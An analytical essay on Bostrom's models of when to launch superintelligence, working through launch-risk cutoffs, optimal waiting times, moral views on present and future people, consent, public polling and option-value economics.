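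Unlike failed surgery, which kills only the patient, a failed launch might kill everyone. One commenter on Bostrom's paper asks what parent would take that gamble with their children's lives. Patients also decide for themselves, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence without asking anyone else. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the analysis lets a utilitarian planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom answers that the patient presumably still has the final say, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision about AI, whoever ought to make it.

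### Launching now or never

Suppose that humanity must either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Bostrom estimates that people now alive would have about 40 years left on average without it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73, the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. After a successful launch, he assumes, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. If the death rate never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, or about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

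(1 − p) · 1400 > 40

which is true for any launch risk below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

The calculation can also allow for better lives. If m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after, the condition becomes

p < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the cutoff would rise to 98.6%. A smaller gain in lifespan would lower it by much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

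These cutoffs apply to the risk that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks the tolerable risk of misalignment could be higher, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But surviving might be no better than dying. One commenter on the paper fears that a small group could use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were on average as bad as a successful one is good, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%.

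Launching immediately may be better than never launching but still much worse than launching later. At a launch risk of 90%, an immediate launch gives people 140 more years of life on average, compared with 40 if there is no launch. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting 15 years gives them almost 800.

The 97% figure has also caused a dispute about what accepting such a risk would mean. In a footnote, Bostrom says p could also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One commenter points out that the calculation then favours a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which the commenter thinks most people would find reprehensible. The commenter adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble, a 97% risk that everyone dies, worse than this plan, because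 the plan's survivors could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions. It leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, and the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. He also suggested that going out and killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. These are good reasons not to treat the figure as advice, but readers who did had some excuse, because the paper's table of these cutoffs is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

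### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom lets launch risk fall at the rate r, as Binder did. Until the launch, everyone faces a death rate of m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the rate is m1 = 1/1400. If the launch takes place after t years, people now alive can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p)/m1

years, where p = p0·e^(−rt). The first term counts the years they live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and then by 1,400 years.

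Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r·p/m1 + 1 > m0·(1 − p)/m1

The left side is what a year of waiting gains: extra life expectancy from a safer launch, plus the year that people live in the meantime. The right side is what it loses, because some people die before a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for p gives the risk cutoff:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The best wait is (1/r)·ln(p0/p*) years, or zero if launch risk is already below the cutoff.

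If launch risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is better than launching immediately only when the starting risk is above about 19%. At a starting risk of 5%, it is best to launch immediately. Another year of safety research would lower the risk by half a percentage point, which would add 7 years to life expectancy, but the chance of dying during that year would reduce it by 33 years. At a starting risk of 20%, the gain and the loss from waiting a year are both about 28 years, and the best wait is only eight months.

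If the starting risk is 50%, the best wait before launching is 9.4 years. People would then get about 910 years of life on average, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Launching after 5 or 15 years would give them about 875, so missing the best date by several years makes little difference.

Bostrom's cutoff is about twenty times as high as the 0.94% in Binder's main example, and the wait starting from 50% is about a quarter as long, because a person is much more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct.

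In this model, repeating the calculation every year would not delay the launch forever, even if the average person always has 40 years left because new people keep being born. The cutoff stays the same while launch risk falls, so if the calculation recommends a three-year delay today, it will recommend a two-year delay next year. One commenter had worried that it might recommend another three years each time.

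### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The table gives the best wait for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Cutoff | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
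| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year figure corrects an error in Bostrom's table, which gives 14.3 years. A reader found the mistake by rerunning the model.

As in Binder's model, the best wait is longest when launch risk falls at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point. That adds 7 years to life expectancy, but the chance of dying before launch subtracts about 17. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is only 0.5% after two years, so waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest when the risk falls by about 8% a year, and even then it is less than ten years. With a starting risk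 of 80%, it never exceeds about twenty years.

### Deaths during the wait

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right remaining life expectancy, 40 years, but real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population and less than a third of the model's rate.

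The assumed number of deaths from other causes makes a large difference near the cutoff. At a launch risk of 19%, another year of safety research lowers the risk by almost two percentage points, which saves about 150 million lives on average. Waiting is not worth it in the model, where 200 million people die of other causes during that year, but it clearly would be if 62 million died.

If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the cutoff would be about 6%. The best wait would then be about 11 years instead of eight months for a starting risk of 20%, and nearly 20 years instead of nine years for a starting risk of 50%. The death rate will rise as people now alive grow older, so the best waits would be somewhat shorter than this, but still much longer than those in the table. The same problem affects the results that follow.

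### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three refinements to the basic model, one after another. The table shows how each changes the best length of time to wait before launch. Launch risk falls by 10% a year in every column except the last, where it falls by 1%.

| Model | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 50%, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | none |
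| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29 years |
| Also making life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | none |
| Also adding risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

The discount rate here covers only impatience, since the death rate already includes the chance of dying first. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, while one of 40 years is worth 18. A successful launch then makes the future less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, so the now-or-never cutoff falls from 97% to 44%.

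With a discount rate ρ, the cutoff for waiting becomes

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

If launch risk falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers this cutoff from 19% to 15% and adds about two years to most waits. The effect is far greater when the risk falls slowly. If it starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 142 years. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so for them this amounts to never launching.

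The better life is after the launch, the stronger the case for launching sooner. Without discounting, this makes almost no difference, because 1,400 years of ordinary life is already such a large gain. Doubling the quality of those years raises the cutoff only from 18.6% to 18.9%. With a 3% discount rate, the same doubling raises it from 15% to 25%.

However good life after the launch might be, the cutoff has an upper limit:

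(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r)

This is Bostrom's counterpart to Binder's cutoff, with the personal death rate and the discount rate in place of the background hazard. The better the future after launch, the less the years before it matter, and the problem becomes maximising the chance of reaching that future. With a 3% discount rate and launch risk falling by 10% a year, the limit is a launch risk of 34%. Even for an infinitely good future, people facing a 50% risk should therefore wait about three and a half years.

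Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life after the launch is longer but no better, the benefits lie decades or centuries ahead, so impatient people value them less and are more willing to wait. If life is also much better, the benefits begin at once, so impatient people prefer to launch sooner. From a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from zero to 5% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better after the launch, but shortens it from 9.2 to 5.7 years if life is twice as good.

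The last refinement is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To represent this, Bostrom assumes that each additional year of life adds less value than the one before. He uses a curvature of 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. With that curvature, doubling a person's remaining life makes it 67% more valuable, so they would refuse the coin toss but accept the gamble if the chance of success were above 60%.

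Risk aversion adds one or two years to most of the waits in the table, but it does not make people very cautious about launching. If the risk starts at 50%, they would still launch once it fell to about 21%. A curvature of 0.35, the highest Bostrom tries, lengthens the wait only from 8.4 to 9 years.

### A cure for ageing without superintelligence

In these models, waiting harms people alive today mainly because they may die of ordinary causes before the launch. If medicine could prevent most of those deaths without superintelligence, they could wait much longer for a safe launch.

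Bostrom imagines becoming confident that a treatment will arrive within five years and slow age-related decline by 90%. Launching in fifty years might then make sense. People would face five years at today's risk of dying and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is about as dangerous as waiting nine and a half years at today's risk. Even before the treatment exists, people who expect it soon have longer lives to look forward to, and therefore more to lose from a failed launch.

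In the basic model, if the death rate fell by 90% in five years' time, the best wait before launch would rise from eight months to about 24 years at a starting risk of 20%, and from 9 years to 32 years at a starting risk of 50%. If the death rate instead halved now, the best wait at a starting risk of 50% would rise from 9 years to about 15 years.

Launching superintelligence could still be worthwhile even if medicine alone raised life expectancy to 1,400 years. In the basic model, superintelligence would then add no benefit, so any launch risk would be too high. But if superintelligence made life twice as good, and people discounted the future at 3% a year, the best choice with a starting risk of 50% would be to wait about 14 years.

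Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall quickly before superintelligence arrives, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, and that specialised AI might help produce one.

One commenter objects that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates the probability of a cure for ageing, even though he says one could push the best launch date back considerably. This gap is serious because, if a cure has a reasonable chance of arriving within twenty years, the short waits in the main tables are too short. Bostrom replied but gave no numbers.

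Other commenters asked about cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make the best launch date later. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but few people use them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable.

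He also pointed out that individuals face dangers other than ageing. A large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many people alive today even if humanity eventually recovered. If people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, he thinks the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

### Whether people would live for 1,400 years

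Several commenters objected that the 1,400-year lifespan is arbitrary and that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million years. He agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He had seen opponents of AI claim or imply that launching it would shorten people's lives on average, and he wanted to show that it could lengthen them even if the risk were high. He added that under his fuller models, an immediate launch would not always be best, even if people could live for a billion years.

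The exact life expectancy after a successful launch matters very little if it is large. In the basic model, replacing 1,400 years with an unlimited lifespan raises the cutoff from 18.6% to 19.2% and shortens the best wait from a starting risk of 50% by about three months. But if people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the cutoff would be 6%, and the best wait from the same starting risk would be nearly 20 years.

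Bostrom does not show that superintelligence would extend lives by as much as he assumes, or that everyone would benefit. One commenter considers a case in which only 3,000 billionaires get the new medicine. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and almost no launch risk would be worth taking.

Less extreme doubts have little effect. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a successful launch extends lives to 1,400 years, and otherwise people live for another 40 years as before. The average is then 176 years. The now-or-never cutoff is still 77%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% is under 12 years, up from 9.4. The basic model gives the same answer if the medicine is certain to work but only one person in ten receives it. Many people would judge these two situations very differently, because in the second, nine people in ten would face the danger of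 the launch so that someone else could live longer.

### More than years of life

Kulveit objects more broadly that people want things a calculation of life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. He also predicted that people would cite the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI, despite its statement that it does not support any particular policy. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

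Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes but doubted that all of them favour delay. Concern for children is a reason to launch later, but concern for ageing parents is a reason to launch sooner. The wish to understand the world may not favour delay either, because most people already depend on technology and institutions they don't understand, and AI might explain them. He said the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis, which the paper leaves out.

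Another commenter doubted that people want extremely long lives, arguing that hardly any society makes them a priority and that many people regard the desire for them as selfish. The commenter asked what the calculation would recommend if longer lives had no value. Under Bostrom's formula for quality of life, if superintelligence doubled the quality of life without lengthening it, the now-or-never cutoff would be 50%. With launch risk falling by 10% a year and no discounting, the cutoff for waiting would be just under 10%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about 16 years. If superintelligence made life neither longer nor better, no risk would be worth taking.

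Even a modest concern for others can considerably delay the launch date people would choose, because waiting somewhat longer than is best for them shortens their life expectancy only slightly. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

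## Whose interests count

People alive today would not all choose the same launch date. Bostrom's basic model assumes everyone has 40 years left to live, but the same formula works for someone with 10 or 60 years left. The table assumes that launch risk falls by 10% a year and that a successful launch gives everyone still alive a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

| Years left without superintelligence | Cutoff | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
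|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | none | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | none | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 13 years |

The gap between old and young is probably wider, because the model spreads deaths evenly over a lifetime. If a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying rises to only about 0.3% a year by age 50, and the starting risk from AI is 50%, that person should wait about 30 years rather than 13.

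People with hard lives also have more to gain from an early launch. With a 3% discount rate and 40 years left, someone whose life would become five times as good should launch once the risk falls to 30%. Someone already comfortable, whose life would improve by only a fifth, should wait until it falls to 18%. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than the secure and satisfied.

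Older people do not seem to see it that way. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73% of those over 65 were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Being concerned about AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting a later launch, and Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow self-interest. Older people may think AI is more dangerous than younger people do, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren.

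### Priority to the worst-off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favors a shorter delay before launching advanced AI, because the worst-off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the sick and elderly cannot wait for the odds of success to improve.

Giving more weight to people with less time left moderately shortens the best wait in a simple case. Suppose half the population has 20 years left and the other half 60, and launch risk starts at 50%. If everyone's years count equally, the best wait is about 7.7 years. If years count double for the half with less time left, it is about 6.4 years.

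People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but Bostrom argues that the difference is too small for them to be able to wait longer for technological maturity. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much narrower, though people in rich countries still have more years left.

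Bostrom's argument ranks people by how well off they are before the launch. A failed launch would kill children, who would count among the very badly off because their lives were so short. A prioritarian who looks at how lives turn out, and gives most weight to the shortest ones, therefore has a reason for caution that the argument leaves out.

The best launch date depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left to live, the old get extra weight and the date moves earlier. If it is having lived only a few years, the young get extra weight and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less.

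Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which gives the two an equal claim. In rich countries this again favours an earlier launch. Today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, so the people with the shortest expected total lifespans are those now around eighty. In poor countries high infant mortality complicates the comparison, and he leaves the answer open.

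### Whether seventy years is enough

The view that Bostrom calls "full cup" would lengthen the wait most. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but that living far beyond seventy adds little. On this view, the promise of 1,400-year lives loses most of its value. The young also have the most at stake, because a failed launch could take away years that the old have already had.

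Suppose a 20-year-old would live, on average, 47 of the 50 years before turning 70. If years after 70 count for nothing, a launch that guaranteed all 50 would justify a risk of at most 6%. If it also doubled the quality of life, it would justify a risk of up to 53%. On this view there is still a case for launching, but it depends almost entirely on making lives better rather than longer.

Many people feel that a death at twenty is a tragedy in a way that a death at ninety is not. Bostrom suspects that this feeling comes largely from the illness, pain and loneliness of old age today. If ninety-year-olds had youthful health, and friends who could expect to live as long, he sees no reason why their next year should be worth less than anyone else's. Even now, the very old often value their remaining time highly. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who interviewed hospital patients aged eighty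 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

These are good reasons to think extra years would be worth having, but they do not settle who should get them first. On a related view in medical ethics, called "fair innings", everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan before anybody gets more. Someone can accept that a ninety-year-old would love another century and still object to endangering a child to provide it. Bostrom notes the difference between the two views, but his reply addresses "full cup". The fair-innings objection would weaken if very long lives became normal, which could happen only after a successful launch.

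### A war that kills almost everyone

Counting only the living also leaves out everyone who might be born later. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

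If only deaths matter, most people are right, because with today's population the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But after the first war, the survivors might rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit pointed out that the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years. The second war would eliminate any human future in that time. He thought people who care less about the number of happy lives than about science, the arts and progress towards a just world should also consider this a disaster, because those projects would end.

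The comparison matters for AI because launches can fail in different ways. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of killing 99% of people, and another has a 9% chance of killing everyone. The second plan has fewer expected deaths, about 720 million compared with 790 million, so it is slightly better on a person-affecting view. It is far worse on the impersonal view if the survivors under the first plan could recover.

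Parfit's conclusion does not convince everyone. Many people think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself, which would mean that the lives extinction prevents are no loss. But this view makes it hard to say what would be wrong if everybody became infertile and then lived out happy lives. One critic of Bostrom's paper is confident that practically any politician would call that a catastrophe.

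### Putting present people first

A supportive commenter on Bostrom's paper thinks policy should usually serve the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be. The commenter argues that if more than 10^23 possible people each get significant weight, everyone alive counts for almost nothing, and that a moral theory with this result is not worth taking seriously. The commenter also admits that the case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. This concession matters because launching can be the best choice in Bostrom's models even when the risk is 19% or more.

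In the same discussion, Bostrom argued that the person-affecting view is closer than the impersonal one to how governments behave, since they spend far more on today's citizens than on preventing climate change and leave debts for later generations to pay. A critic replied that governments also plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic is right that this difference matters most when the danger is extinction, because a government that leaves debts to later generations can still be unwilling to risk there being no later generations.

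Another objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. If people in the year 1000 had been offered a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, they should have accepted under Bostrom's now-or-never model. If they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, among Bostrom's harshest critics, complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being at the expense of their other wishes. He himself cares about future generations, a wish the model leaves out. He also accuses Bostrom of choosing an assumption that favours haste while remaining free to disown the conclusion. Bostrom has said that the impersonal analysis "might never get done", which gives the complaint some force.

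Bostrom's best reply is that philosophers regularly work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that he did the same for the impersonal view in his earlier papers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls arguments about the distant future an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. But Bostrom's models show that concern for people now alive does not automatically favor caution, so Häggström may need those arguments after all.

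Alternatively, he could rely on what living people want for the world after their deaths. These wishes can lengthen the best wait considerably, but only if people hold them very strongly. If everyone values humanity's survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life, the best wait in the basic model grows by only about three months from a starting risk of 50%. If they value it as much as 1,400 extra years, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 17.

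### Who gets to decide

Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asks them. Häggström points out that the leaders of AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

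Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not think everyone should have a veto, because that would prohibit almost any large project. He also warns against treating consent to one risk as consent to many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If each new model carried that risk separately, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

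A common reply is that we endanger one another all the time without asking. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites driving to work and passing on the flu. These cases show that imposing a risk is not always wrong. But the risk from each car journey is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from the practice, and drivers must follow rules that voters can change. None of this is true when a company decides on its own to launch superintelligence at a 19% risk.

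Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. The commenter who supports Bostrom compares a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. An opponent answers that the disease is what kills the patient, and that people sue a factory that gives them cancer but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. A ban on AI falls somewhere between the gunman's act and the scientist's. Like the gunman, the government would stop other people from helping, but it would do so because their help might kill everyone. Even so, a person dying of cancer could fairly object to being outvoted by people who have time to wait.

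The world has not voted on how fast to develop AI, but recent polls give some idea of what Americans think. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, 8% think it is developing too slowly, and a quarter think the pace is about right. The headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, says that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

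Most people also want proof of safety first. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% the ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% support fast, unregulated development. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% in that survey said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted confirmation that it would be safe and controllable before anyone develops it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for such restrictions. AP-NORC does not, and it also found a clear majority worried about the pace.

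These results are evidence that the public, at least in the United States, would not consent to a hurried launch. They do not show how much risk people would accept in exchange for much longer lives, which is a different question from whether AI is moving too fast. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to a thousand.

### Deciding while unsure

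Someone who finds both the person-affecting and the impersonal view partly convincing may still need to choose a date. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the cutoff is 19% in Bostrom's basic model for people now alive. It is about 1% in Binder's model of humanity's survival with a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The table compares several dates on each measure.

| Launch after | Launch risk | Life expectancy of people now alive | Humanity's chance of success |
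|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| 15 years | 10% | 875 years | 88% |
| 19 years | 7% | 825 years | 91% |
| 24 years | 4% | 755 years | 94% |
| 38 years | 1% | 560 years | 95% |

There is more than one way to split the difference. The midpoint between the two risk cutoffs is 10%, which means launching after 15 years. Using the midpoint between the two launch dates instead means launching after 24 years, when the risk is 4%.

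A more principled method is to average the value of each date across the two views, weighted by how likely each view is to be correct. This requires a common scale, and no agreed way exists to compare a year of somebody's life with a percentage point in humanity's chance of survival. If the scale is the number of lives, the enormous future population dominates, and the best date is close to 38 years even for someone who gives the impersonal view only a 1% chance of being correct. Another option is to assume that the choice between 9.4 and 38 years matters equally on both views. If the views are also equally likely to be correct, the best date is about 19 years.

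Bostrom and Ord have suggested instead imagining a "moral parliament", in which each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Here they could agree to launch after 19 years, which is better both for people now alive and for humanity's chance of success than tossing a coin between launching after 9.4 years and after 38. The coin toss would give people now alive an average of about 735 years of life and humanity an 88% chance of success.

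The delegates' agreement depends partly on what would happen without one. A standard rule in bargaining theory picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If having no deal means the coin toss, the rule again gives about 19 years. If it means that somebody launches immediately at a 50% risk, the rule gives between 12 and 13 years. An immediate launch would be bad on both views but worse on the impersonal one, so the impersonal view's delegates would concede more to prevent it.

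The delegates can also bargain over more than the launch date. If more safety research made launch risk fall by 20% a year instead of 10%, the two sides' preferred waits would shrink to about 7 and 21 years, and both sides would be better off. Better medicine would make the person-affecting delegates willing to wait longer, so the impersonal side might offer to pay for it in return for a later launch.

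## Irreversible outcomes and the value of waiting to learn

The launch dates calculated so far assume that people know how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly the danger will fall, but informed people disagree widely about both. Critics of an early launch can therefore also argue that it seems sensible to wait until we know more, because people who regret waiting can launch the following year, while nobody can reverse a launch that has killed everyone.

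Binder's and Bostrom's timing models already treat a failed launch as permanent, so adding irreversibility alone would not change them. They leave out the chance to learn something while waiting and then act on it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Building a dam or keeping the valley

The idea that waiting to learn has value comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wilderness when nobody could restore it afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied the same problem.

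Suppose a dam would be worth 10. The valley it would flood is worth either 16 or nothing, with equal odds, depending on whether rare species live there. If the government must decide now, building the dam is the better choice, because the valley is worth 8 on average. Now suppose a survey could settle the question in a year, and a year's delay would lower the value of the dam to 9. If the valley proves worthless, the government builds the dam and gets 9. Otherwise, it keeps the valley and gets 16. Waiting is therefore worth 12.5 on average, compared with 10 for building now. If engineers could later remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, there would be no reason to wait.

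Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two measures of this benefit. The first is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Without the survey, that person would build the dam a year late and get 9, so learning is worth 3.5. The second is the net gain from waiting instead of building now, which is only 2.5 because waiting also means losing a year of electricity.

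Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to build a factory. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* points out that most investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed while the company learns more about prices and costs. Real-options theory therefore treats the chance to invest like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A factory may be worth postponing even if it would probably make a profit. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the rule that a company should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

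According to the OECD, this reasoning applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. What people learn must also be able to change their decision. If the survey could only show that the valley was worth 4 or 8, the government would build the dam either way, and the survey would waste a year. Similarly, a pause in AI development has no option value if nobody studies the danger during it, or if the results could not change anyone's plans.

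### A launch with an unknown risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is either 2% or 40%, with equal odds, and five years of safety work would cut either risk to a quarter of its size. The work has no effect until it is finished. A successful launch today is worth 100 points, a catastrophe is worth nothing, and each year of delay subtracts one point.

Launching now carries an average risk of 21%, so it is worth 79. Waiting five years lowers the average risk to about 5% but loses five points, so it is worth about 90. Suppose instead that a test after one year would reveal the true risk. If the risk is 2%, people should launch at once, which is worth 97. If it is 40%, they should finish the safety work, which is worth 85. Waiting for the test is therefore worth 91 on average.

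Testing is the best plan, worth 12 points more than launching now. Almost 11 of those points come from the safety work, and only just over one comes from learning. The table shows how this result depends on how much is lost by delaying.

| Cost of each year's delay | Launch now | Wait five years | Test after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 79 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| 1 point | 79 | 89.8 | 91.0 |
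| 2.5 points | 79 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| 6 points | 79 | 64.8 | 76.0 |

Testing is best if each year of delay loses between about 0.4 and 5 points. If the loss is smaller, it is best to finish the safety work whatever the test shows, so the test has no value. If the loss is larger, it is best to launch immediately.

These harms from delay roughly correspond to the moral views. On the impersonal view, a year's delay does little harm beyond the background hazard, which might be 0.1%. On a person-affecting view, the main harm is the deaths before the launch, about 0.8% of people a year in reality and 2.5% in Bostrom's basic model. If the test is reassuring in this example, someone who cares only about people alive today should launch early, while someone who cares mainly about the long-run future should still finish the work first.

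The ranking also depends on what people believe before the test. If they think there is less than about a 4% chance that the risk is 40%, launching now is better than waiting a year to find out. If the risk is either 20% or 40%, the test is useless, because after the first year finishing the work is worthwhile whenever launch risk is above 5.3%, and both figures are well above that.

### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

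Arrow and Fisher's argument is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) notes that some conclusions need to be modified when partial development is possible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time.

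Some industries can adopt AI before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly it should spread. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the harm is proportional to how capable the technology is, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes.

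A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ · λ · η · L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is its total loss if it could not. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half. Harm in each sector is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The safest sectors should therefore adopt first, and the most dangerous ones should wait for decades.

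If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60. Under the formula, the safest sector switches sooner when improvement is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18. Full adoption takes longer because faster improvement also makes harm grow faster in dangerous sectors. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent harm that starts at 1 a year adds up to 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and to 500 if it grows by 3.8%.

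Much of this difference arises because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 6%, the totals would be 29 and 45. The result also reverses when the harm is smaller than the benefit, and faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

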